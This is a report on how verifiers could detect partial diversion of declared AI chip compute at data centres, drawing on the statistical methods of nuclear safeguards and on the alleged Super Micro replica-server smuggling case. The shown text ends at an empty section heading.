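# Detecting partial diversion of declared AI compute from usage records and hardware checks

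## What partial diversion is and how detection is measured

Partial diversion of AI compute occurs when a data centre operator declares what its chips are for, then uses part of their capacity for something else and the rest as declared. The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI computation, such as the NVIDIA H100. Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of them for months, so anyone who wants to know who is building such models has good reason to track the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) chose chips over other things to track because electricity has too many ordinary uses, and algorithms and stored data take up too little space.

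The operator runs the chips and makes the declaration, its statement of which chips it holds and what work they did. The verifier is the outside party that checks the declaration and does not take it on trust. (Baker and colleagues call the operator the "Prover", a word from computer security.)

Both sides need units. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, busy or not. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic, and researchers usually state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. Manufacturers advertise a peak rate in FLOP per second, which real work does not reach; utilisation is the share of that peak that a workload achieves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, combine these in a formula for auditing how much computing a cloud company has supplied to a customer:

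computation in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

### Where such checks would apply

The United States already limits who may have its advanced AI chips, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a recurring problem of chips that are exported legally and then end up in China. For these export controls, the verifier could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces them, or it could be the exporter or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald sort the possible checks by what they establish: where the chips are, who has them, and whether the computing serves a prohibited purpose. A bill called the Chip Security Act would make some checks compulsory. The text before the House Rules Committee (2026) in June requires exported chips to have a mechanism for reliably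 verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them, and a 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as such a mechanism. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had still to pass. So far the controls have mostly concerned where chips are. As of July 2026 they did not directly cover renting chips over the internet, though in November the Commerce Department took what Eastland calls a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. The further the rules extend to remote access, the more important it becomes to check what chips are used for.

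International agreements on AI development are the other setting, which is still hypothetical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral deal, such as a ban on training runs above an agreed amount of computation. An operator that cheated on such a deal would have a state's resources behind it. Verification would have to cover how known chips are used as well as where they are, and Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods need years of research first. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build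 Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither includes any means of verification. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export checks could serve as a trial run for the methods a treaty would need.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

A verifier checking a declared data centre starts with an address and a list of chips, and checks whether the list and the stated uses account for all the computing the chips could do. Finding undeclared data centres is a different task, which relies on intelligence work, satellite images and tracing chip sales.

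Baker and colleagues label the two jobs separately. Subgoal 2A is to verify that declared clusters have no large undeclared uses, and subgoal 2B is to verify that no large undeclared clusters exist. (Their subgoals 1A and 1B cover whether the declared work happened as stated and whether it complied with the rules.) Partial diversion belongs to 2A. The usual approach is compute accounting, which means checking that declared and verified uses add up to the computation the chips did or could have done. Other researchers draw a similar distinction. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list verifying the location of chips and verifying their workloads as separate open problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre and treats hidden clusters as out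 of scope.

In practice, diversion from declared sites overlaps somewhat with the use of undeclared data centres, because a chip that leaves a declared site has to run somewhere. A shortfall at a declared site may therefore be the first sign of a hidden site. Baker and colleagues count inspecting chips, to confirm that nobody has sent them to an undeclared data centre, as a contribution to 2B. Scher and Thiergart likewise prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings, since covert data centres may be hard to spot and the supply chain for AI chips is narrow.

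### Removal, substitution and time diversion

An operator can divert part of a declared site's compute in three ways. The crude one is removal, in which the operator takes some chips away. In substitution, the operator takes good chips and leaves weaker, broken or fake units in their slots, which are still counted as whole chips. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 smuggling case in which US prosecutors allege something similar, with non-working replica servers standing in for equipment already on its way to China. In time diversion, every chip stays in place, but part of its running time goes to undeclared work.

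Take a declared site with 10,000 accelerators and a month of 730 hours. Its capacity is 7.3 million chip-hours. The operator diverts 5% of that, or 365,000 chip-hours, in one of the three ways:

| | Removal | Substitution | Time diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator does | Takes away 500 chips | Swaps 1,000 chips for units of half capacity | Gives 5% of every chip's hours to undeclared work |
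| Units in the racks | 9,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Full-capacity chips in the racks | 9,500 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours per unit left for declared work | 730 | 730 | 693.5 |
| Capacity left for declared work, in full-strength chip-hours | 6,935,000 | 6,935,000 | 6,935,000 |

The declared site loses the same amount of compute in every column, but each kind of diversion leaves different traces. Counting units in racks will reveal removal but not substitution or time diversion. Testing whether each unit performs like a real chip will also reveal substitution, but it will miss time diversion because all 10,000 chips are present and working properly. The 36.5 hours diverted from each chip could be spread out as 72 minutes every day, or taken as a single block of about a day and a half in which the whole site does only diverted work.

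In substitution, the operator removes 1,000 full-strength chips, which can supply 730,000 chip-hours a month elsewhere, but it must find 1,000 half-strength units to replace them. The 5% figure counts only the compute lost at the declared site.

### What 5% would buy

Assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which would be a peak of 10¹⁵ at 40% utilisation. These are round numbers chosen for the example, and the result moves in proportion to them. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the diverted share comes to

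365,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP a month.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a useful yardstick, though newer models have since overtaken it. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP a month, the operator would need about 38 months to match that, which would make the diversion nearly pointless for an operator in a hurry. Epoch AI's table of large models gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 40 months, but marks the estimate as "low-precision", so the difference means little.

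Whether 5% is a lot depends on the size of the site and on what the rule forbids. At a site ten times larger than the 10,000-chip one, 5% would reach the GPT-4 figure in about four months. That is not much longer than the original run, which took 90 to 100 days according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's much larger Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, and 5% of that is slightly more than one a month. But Epoch AI's table puts the later model Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 10,000-chip operator would need about 73 years to reach that by diverting 5%.

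Baker and colleagues aim their methods at "large-scale" use, which they define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. The example's diversion, worth 500 chips, falls below that threshold, while the larger site's 5,000 would exceed it. Ten ordinary sites that each diverted 5% would also exceed it if the operator could pool the diverted chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on one model, could let several modest clusters carry out a large run together. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against violations that add up across subgoals, such as setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall threshold.

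### Detection probability, false alarms and size

Detection probability is the chance that a check raises an alarm when a diversion of a stated size has happened. The miss probability, m, is one minus the detection probability, so a check with a detection probability of 95% has m = 0.05. The false-alarm rate is how often the check raises an alarm when nobody has diverted anything. A detection probability is only informative alongside a false-alarm rate, because a verifier who raises an alarm every month detects every diversion but also raises a false alarm in every month without one.

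*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for signs of model training in the electricity a data centre draws. On simulated data, with an operator who makes no attempt to hide, the method detects at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate also needs a unit of time. At an honest site, 1% per month would mean about one false alarm every eight years, while 1% per five-minute reading would mean about 88 in a 730-hour month.

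The probability of detection depends heavily on how much compute is diverted. Suppose a monthly check estimates the share of the site's capacity that is missing, with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 2% of capacity (an invented figure). To keep false alarms to 1% of honest months, the verifier has to set the alarm 2.33 standard deviations above zero, at a reading of about 4.7% missing. An operator who diverts 1% of capacity will then trigger the alarm in about 3% of months. The monthly detection probability rises to 57% for a 5% diversion and reaches 95% only when the diversion is about 8%.

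Saying that this check "detects diversion" is too vague, because detection depends on how much compute is diverted. With m = 0.05 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the check finds diversion of 8% in a month, finds 5% about half the time, and is nearly useless for diversion of 1%. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise with methods that rely on random sampling and approximation.

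A verifier can detect more diversion by tolerating more false alarms. If 5% of honest months may trigger one, or one month in 20 on average, the threshold drops to 3.3% and the probability of detecting the 5% diversion rises from 57% to 80%. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to an ambiguous finding, which escalate from requests for clarification through focused investigations to temporary pauses of whole clusters. An honest operator will tolerate a request for clarification, but a pause costs money, and a rival state may suspect the verifier of wanting one.

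Collecting more data is a better route, where it works. If the operator diverts 5% every month and the errors are independent, averaging a year of readings cuts the standard deviation from 2% to about 0.6%. The smallest diversion that the verifier finds with 95% probability then falls from 8% to about 2.3%. Averaging does not remove an error that repeats every month. If the verifier consistently underestimates the utilisation that the chips can reach, it puts the site's capacity too low each time, and an operator who knows this can use the overlooked capacity indefinitely. More data also doesn't help when the diversion has no effect on what the check measures. A rack count, for example, can't detect stolen hours, so the detection probability stays at the false-alarm rate however many racks the inspector visits.

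A sensible operator will pick the route that the checks cover worst. Baker and colleagues make this point about their subgoals, where the detection probability of the whole scheme is roughly that of its weakest part, and it also applies to removal, substitution and time diversion at a single site. They add that an operator might spread small violations over several routes, and the odds of detection would then depend on how the checks correlate. The operator in the example could take 2% by removal, 1% by substitution and 2% in hours, and each piece would be harder to find than the whole. Nuclear inspectors have long had the same concern about size. They call a defect gross if all or nearly all of an item's material is missing, partial if part of it is missing, and bias if only a very small part is missing.

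## How nuclear inspectors look for missing fractions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes for the United Nations, has dealt with partial diversion since its first field inspection in 1962. States declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

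The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes how plant operators account for nuclear material and how inspectors check those accounts. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It records each transfer and takes a physical inventory about once a year. Inspectors compare the records with the state's reports, count the items and check their identities against the inventory list. They then measure a random sample of items and compare each reading with the declared value. Finally, they check whether everything that entered the area has either left or is still there. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has disturbed the verified items.

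The agency also decides in advance how large a loss it wants to find. It bases this goal on the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, and 75 kg for the uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the agency should cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. With a smaller goal, inspectors would have to measure more items, because there would be fewer falsified ones to find.

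### Gross, partial and bias defects

A defect is a statistically significant difference between what the operator declared for an item and what the inspector measured. Inspectors use different tests for three sizes of defect. For a gross defect, an attributes test is enough, which gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether a container gives off the expected radiation. Smaller defects need a variables test, which measures a quantity on a continuous scale. The smallest need a very precise variables test, such as weighing the item and analysing a sample of its contents in a laboratory.

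*Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) gives one instrument of each class for spent reactor fuel. The fuel sits under water in assemblies, which are bundles of thin rods called pins.

| Defect | Missing from the item | Instrument for spent fuel | Smallest loss it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or nearly all | ICVD, a viewer for the glow of the fuel under water | Every pin gone |
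| Partial | A part | DCVD, a digital version of the viewer | About 30% of pins |
| Bias | A very small part | PGET, a scanner that maps gamma rays from the pins | 0.38% of pins |

The labels are not strict. The IAEA's glossary calls the PGET scanner a partial-defect system, though it also notes that the scanner can find a single missing pin. For planning, the threshold in the last column matters more than the label. Precise measurements take more time and money, so inspectors often verify a large sample with quick instruments and only a small part of it with the most precise one.

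### How many items to measure

Suppose a store holds N items, d of which the operator has falsified. An inspector picks n items at random, and we assume for now that the inspector recognises any falsified item among them. The problem is to find the smallest n for which the probability of picking no falsified items is at most m.

Any particular falsified item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. For the inspector to miss the diversion, all d of them have to escape, which happens with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to m and solving for n gives the rule that the IAEA uses:

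n = N(1 − m^(1/d)), rounded up.

The number d comes from the goal amount. If a store has 300 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, an operator who wants 8 kg has to empty at least 10 of them. With m = 0.05 the rule gives 300 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 77.7, so the inspector measures 78 cans.

The formula is an approximation because it treats each falsified can's chance of escaping inspection as independent of the others. Once one falsified can has escaped, the inspector's 78 picks all fall among the other 299, so each of those is slightly more likely to be picked. The formula therefore slightly overstates the miss probability. The exact figure for 78 cans is 4.7%, and 77 cans would have been enough.

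A detection probability of 95% is higher than the agency usually requires. It commonly uses 20%, 50% or 90%, which would mean measuring 7, 21 or 62 cans in this store. Even at the lowest level, a cheating operator has a one-in-five chance of being caught at each inspection.

The operator does not have to empty the cans. It could take the same 8 kg in smaller portions:

| Taken from each can | Cans falsified | Cans to measure for m = 0.05 |
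|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 78 |
| Half | 20 | 42 |
| A tenth | 100 | 9 |

If a thief takes a little material from each of many cans, inspectors are more likely to select a falsified can but less likely to recognise it. Measuring nine cans is therefore enough only if the instrument can reliably detect that a tenth of a can's contents is missing.

### Selecting a defect and recognising it

Detection therefore has two parts. The selection probability is the chance that at least one falsified item ends up in the sample. The identification probability, q, is the chance that the measurement then shows the item to be defective. If q is the same for every falsified item and the readings err independently, the miss probability becomes roughly

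m = (1 − q × n/N)^d.

With 10 emptied cans in the store and 78 measurements, the chance of detection falls from 95% at q = 1 to about 75% at q = 0.5 and 23% at q = 0.1. If q is below about 0.26, even measuring all 300 cans gives less than a 95% chance of detection, and at q = 0 the chance is zero for any sample size.

The value of q depends on the size of the defect and on where the inspector sets the alarm threshold. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that raises an alarm if the operator's and the inspector's values for an item differ by more than three standard deviations of the combined measurement error. If that standard deviation is 5% of the item's contents, the alarm threshold is a 15% shortfall. The test then flags about 98% of items that are 25% short, half of those that are 15% short,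 and only about 2% of those that are 5% short.

These percentages assume that errors follow a normal distribution, but the errors of real instruments may not. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a more direct method, in which researchers measured fuel elements as they removed plates from them, then fitted curves to the results. A verifier of AI chips could find q in the same way, by testing deliberately weakened units.

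An operator who knows the instruments' thresholds will stay just below one of them. Joyce and colleagues work through an example of a pond with 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and about 2 kg of plutonium, so a significant quantity is 384 pins. The inspectors make 25 measurements with the scanner, 65 with the digital viewer and 10 with the simpler viewer. The operator's best plan is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just under the digital viewer's 30% threshold. Only the 25 scanner measurements can then detect the diversion, with a probability of about 13%. If the operator took 29 pins from each of the 14 assemblies, the 65 digital viewer measurements could detect it too, and by the same arithmetic the probability would rise to about 40%. If the operator instead took one pin from each of 384 assemblies, the scanner would almost certainly detect a missing pin.

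Operators can also reduce q by disguising an item. Lloyd and Goddard (2020), in *Ability of non-destructive assay techniques to identify sophisticated material partial defects*, studied the removal of 100 g of plutonium from the centre of a 1,000 g can of plutonium oxide powder. They considered weighing, calorimetry (which measures heat), gamma-ray spectroscopy and neutron multiplicity counting, which counts neutrons that arrive singly, in pairs and in triplets. The diverter in the study refills the can with aluminium to restore the weight, americium-241 to restore the heat and californium-252 to restore the neutron pairs.

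Neutron counting exposed the loss. The counts of neutron pairs and triplets were statistically indistinguishable before and after, but the count of single neutrons had changed detectably. Californium also decays fairly quickly, so after 161 days the count of pairs had fallen detectably too. Lloyd and Goddard find this reassuring, because the disguise needs exactly the right amounts of californium and americium. But the result covers only one can and one recipe, and a better recipe might be harder to detect. A filler that matches one signal may not match another, so several physically different measurements of the same item are more useful than one measurement repeated.

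### Material unaccounted for

Measuring single items does not show whether a plant as a whole has lost anything, especially where the material is powder or liquid that moves through pipes. For this the agency uses the material balance. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is

MUF = starting inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory.

With perfect measurements and complete records, an honest plant would have a MUF of zero. In practice, all four terms carry measurement error, so inspectors calculate the standard deviation of MUF and check whether the actual figure is too large for error to explain. An operator can exploit this by removing material and recording the remaining stock truthfully, hoping the missing amount will pass as error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF".

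The method detects losses less reliably at bigger plants, because the error grows with the amount of material handled while the significant quantity stays fixed. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, modelled factories that make low-enriched uranium fuel. The standard deviation of MUF was about 0.3% of annual throughput, or 596 kg of uranium at a 200-ton plant and 1,781 kg at a 600-ton plant. A significant quantity at 3% enrichment is 2,500 kg. At a 5% false-alarm rate, those figures imply that the balance alone would reveal a loss of that size over 99% of the time at the small plant, but only about 40% of the time at the large one.

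Cochran makes the same objection about reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. He puts their usual balance difference at 0.5% to 1% of throughput. For a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, that is half to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and he concludes that a state with such a plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

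### The D statistic

Falsifying the records is another way to hide a theft. If the operator removes material but still lists it as present, MUF shows nothing, because the inspectors calculate it from the operator's own figures. Only the inspectors' own measurements can expose this. They can test each item separately, or they can add up the differences with the D statistic:

D = N × (sum of operator's value − inspector's value over the n measured items) / n.

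D estimates how much material is missing from the whole group of N items. Suppose the operator of the 300-can store instead skims 3.3% from every can, which also comes to 8 kg. Each comparison has a random error of 5% and a shared calibration error of 0.5% (both invented figures). The inspector measures 78 cans.

Each can looks almost normal on its own, so an item-by-item test with the alarm at three standard deviations flags it only about 1% of the time. The chance of at least one alarm among 78 cans is slightly over half, but the test would also raise an alarm in about 10% of inspections of a store with nothing missing. D has a standard deviation of about 1.8 kg, so an alarm at three standard deviations, or 5.4 kg, detects the 8 kg loss about 92% of the time and gives false alarms in only about 0.1% of inspections. At the same false-alarm rate, the item-by-item test would detect the loss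 about 2% of the time.

*The effectiveness of sampling plans* makes the same comparison in general terms and concludes that D is better at finding bias defects, because random errors tend to cancel in a sum while small thefts in the same direction add up. For gross defects, the item-by-item test is the natural choice, since one empty can is enough to show that material is missing.

Calibration errors do not cancel. Burr and colleagues give the standard deviation of D, in the simplest case, as

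N × √(σ_R²/n + σ_S²),

where σ_R is the random error per item and σ_S is the systematic error that all the items share. Measuring more items shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. In the example, the calibration error contributes 300 × 0.004 kg = 1.2 kg however many cans the inspector measures. An operator who skimmed only 1 kg a year would be safe from this test, although years of skimming would eventually add up if the inspectors kept a cumulative account.

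The chance of detection also depends on where the theft happens. Reardon and colleagues found that inspectors could meet the detection goal for gross defects anywhere in the fuel factory if they had the staff to test enough items. They could also find partial and bias defects before workers loaded the fuel pellets into rods, though perhaps not as reliably as the goal required. After loading, they probably could not find these smaller defects without extra measures such as surveillance.

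### The plutonium in Tokai's glove boxes

Plants that divert nothing also have balance differences, sometimes for years. In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, publicised a discrepancy of about 70 kg of plutonium at a Japanese fuel fabrication plant in Tokai. The plutonium had settled as dust inside the plant's 17 glove boxes, the sealed chambers in which technicians handle it. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that the designers had expected about 1.5 kg to stick in each box, or about 25 kg in all, but three of the boxes contained 43 kg.

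The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reports the same for those three boxes and adds about 29 kg in the other 14, for a total of 72 kg. The article says engineers and inspectors noticed the build-up soon after the plant opened in October 1988. A 1990 inspection found about 20 kg. The Nuclear Control Institute wrote in a letter that the 70 kg equaled about nine significant quantities and a tenth of the plant's annual throughput. North Korea later quoted the letter in a complaint circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994*.

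The evidence suggested that no plutonium had been diverted. Instruments showed that the plutonium was in the boxes, and even Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent critic of Japan's nuclear programme, doubted that it had left the plant. But the instruments had an official error margin of 10%, or 7 kg on a total of 70 kg. Some engineers put the margin at 15%, or 10.5 kg, which is more than the significant quantity of 8 kg. The measurements could therefore explain nearly all of the difference without ruling out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

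Finding out for certain meant dismantling and cleaning the glove boxes, and WISE quotes an official who said replacing one would cost tens of millions of dollars. The problem recurred in Japan's accounts. CNIC's *Data* on the country's plutonium stocks attributes most of the MUF for 2004 to material that had stuck to glove-box equipment over time, and that Japan could add to the accounts once it could measure it.

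### Combining several checks

If several checks fail independently of one another, the chance that a diversion gets past all of them is the product of their miss probabilities:

m (combined) = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ …

Joyce and colleagues give an example in which an operator takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of another 10, in a pond of 2,000 assemblies. Inspectors measure 97 assemblies with the scanner, which can detect the missing pins in any of the 31. They measure 162 others with the digital viewer, which can detect them only in the 10 that are missing 30 pins. The scanner sample has about a 21% chance of including none of the 31, and the viewer sample has about a 41% chance of including none of the 10. The chance that both methods miss is the product of the two, about 9%, so the inspectors detect the diversion about 91% of the time. Combining checks also increases false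 alarms, since two independent checks with a 1% false-alarm rate each will produce at least one false alarm nearly 2% of the time.

The multiplication is valid here because the inspectors choose both samples at random and make both measurements themselves. In general, the second factor should be the chance that the second check misses a diversion given that the first has missed it. Two checks that each miss 30% of diversions will together miss 9% if they are independent. But if both read the same operator's ledger and are fooled by the same forgeries, they miss the same diversions, so the second check adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 30%.

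A nuclear plant's figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) and an audit of its reports both rely on the operator's records, so one consistent forgery can satisfy both. The inspectors' own estimate of MUF also uses the operator's figure for any group of items they did not measure. The agency guards against this partly by authenticating the data from its instruments, including those it shares with operators. It also sometimes inspects two plants at once, to prevent an operator from lending material from one to the other and having inspectors count it twice.

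### How far the comparison with compute holds

Nuclear inspection methods also work well for detecting removed or substituted chips. A chip that has left the site is a gross defect, a replacement with half the performance is a partial defect, and the sample-size rule applies to accelerators as well as cans of nuclear material. Chips are in some ways easier to check because they come in whole units with serial numbers and, unlike nuclear material, don't collect as dust in the equipment. Lending is still a problem because an operator could bring chips back for an inspection or show the same ones at two sites.

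An inspector who overlooks missing plutonium one month can still find the gap the next, because the plutonium stays missing until someone returns it. Diverting chip-hours doesn't change the next inventory, so a later count of the chips won't reveal it.

The IAEA's definitions allow for events of this kind. The probability of selecting an event depends on how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site diverts its 5% as one 36.5-hour block in a 730-hour month, and the work leaves no trace once it ends. An unannounced visit at a random moment has a 5% chance of falling within the block. Reaching a 95% detection probability would take 59 such visits a month, even if inspectors always recognised undeclared work and the operator never had time to stop it. If the operator removed 500 chips instead, the gap would be there whenever inspectors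 visited.

A material balance is also less informative for compute. Nuclear material has to be somewhere, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is suspicious when measurement error cannot explain it. An unused chip-hour expires, and the inventory afterwards looks the same as if the operator had used it in secret. A balance of compute therefore depends on records of what the chips were doing, and downtime or misjudged utilisation can create innocent discrepancies in it, as plutonium dust left in the equipment did at Tokai.

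A closer nuclear parallel is the misuse of a declared enrichment plant. Cochran quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, who said that operators of centrifuge plants could understate their capacity, feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors' monthly visit and make extra low-enriched uranium. According to Miller, safeguards could not detect this as of 2005. They had become much better at detecting highly enriched uranium, because its particles settle on surfaces, where inspectors can later collect them by wiping. Particles of the extra low-enriched uranium would not stand out, because the declared output was the same kind of product. Undeclared AI training on a cluster with plenty of declared training poses a similar problem, and the operator does not need any undeclared feed material.

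Inspectors have other ways to monitor use as well as stock. They make unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, and at some research reactors they continuously measure the temperature and flow of the coolant, which shows how much power the reactor has produced and whether it could have irradiated undeclared material. Continuous measurement leaves a record that inspectors can check later. If a data centre had a complete record of its chip-hours that the operator could not alter, a verifier could sample it long after the event. If 5% of the entries were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry, and the verifier could check the whole sample in a single visit. The main difficulty would then be recognising a false entry, which the verifier would do with probability q.

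## Counting chips on site: the Super Micro replicas

The most direct way to check a declared site is to go there and compare the chips with the operator's list. Avellar and Grunewald describe how inspectors could do this for exported chips. The inspectors would be from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or from private auditors it accredits, though no accreditation system exists yet. Before the visit, the company would hand over its export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, an inventory list with serial numbers, a map of the racks and logs of the chips' arrival. It would also name the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

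At the site, the inspectors check that the number of chips matches the records, and they read the serial numbers on a random sample. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, along with screenshots of the matching inventory records. Their report lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

All of this depends on an up-to-date list of the chips at each site, which BIS often lacks. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many are at a given site today. General record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but Data Center Validated End Users, which are data-centre operators that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to others. Without a list, an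 inspector might still notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner has bought, but could not tell if 5% of them were missing.

### The replicas in the warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

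Inspections were a known obstacle to the alleged diversion. Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell in late 2024 to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a report cited by Fortune (2025). According to the indictment, as recounted in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff also put shipments to Company-1 on hold and began audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

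Prosecutors say the defendants also staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas, in warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and labels and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

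Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. They include conspiracy to violate export controls and, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the allegations against both remain unproven. The court has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

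If the prosecutors' account is right, a larger sample would not have helped the inspectors, because the real servers had already left for China and any server they picked would have been a replica. Plugging one in would have exposed it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, check labels for signs of tampering, and compare the people they meet with the names they received in advance. They also suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, followed by attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key.

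### How many chips to check

A more cautious operator would take only part of the stock, as in the example of a site with 10,000 accelerators. Sample size then matters as well as recognition. The rule from nuclear inspection, adjusted for an identification probability q, is

n = N(1 − m^(1/d)) / q, rounded up,

with N = 10,000, m = 0.05 and d missing or fake chips.

| Missing or fake chips | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0 |
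|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 60 | 120 | 598 | No sample is enough |
| 50 (0.5%) | 582 | 1,164 | 5,816 | No sample is enough |
| 5 (0.05%) | 4,508 | 9,015 | No sample is enough | No sample is enough |

If the test recognises every fake, inspectors need to check only 60 of the site's 10,000 chips to find a 5% loss, or 500 fakes. Finding five missing chips would mean checking almost half the site, which is rarely worthwhile, since five chips can do only 0.05% of the site's work. If the test recognises only half the fakes, the sample needed to find 500 fakes doubles to 120 chips. If inspectors only read labels and the replicas carry the right labels, q is zero, and they could read all 10,000 without finding a fake.

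Detecting substitution also depends on the test. In the example, the operator swaps 1,000 chips for units of half the capacity. Because this affects more chips, a sample of 30 would be large enough if the inspectors could recognise a half-capacity unit every time. To do that, they would have to measure how fast each sampled unit runs, because the operator could have moved the serial number stickers and the replacements would still switch on.

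The q = 0.5 column also assumes, generously, that each fake has an independent chance of passing the test. Replicas from one workshop are likely to share strengths and flaws. If inspectors are 50% sure that their test works on a given design, and the operator uses only that design, the inspectors' chance of detecting the fakes stays near 50% however many units they test.

Inspectors need to pick serial numbers from the declared list and then ask to see those chips, because a sample picked from the units in front of them can never include a missing chip. They should also spread the sample across the site. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so 10,000 chips would fill 139 racks, and an operator could remove 500 by emptying about seven. An inspector who took all 60 chips from one randomly chosen rack would have only about a 5% chance of choosing one of those seven. Choosing 60 chips independently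 would mean opening about 49 racks, which is slower but gives a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip.

A single missing chip in the sample does not prove diversion, because someone may have misread a number or put a chip in the wrong rack. If 500 chips were gone, a sample of 60 would include three of them on average. If even one is missing, inspectors would naturally look for it, then count the whole site if nobody can produce it.

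### Inspections by video and chips by courier

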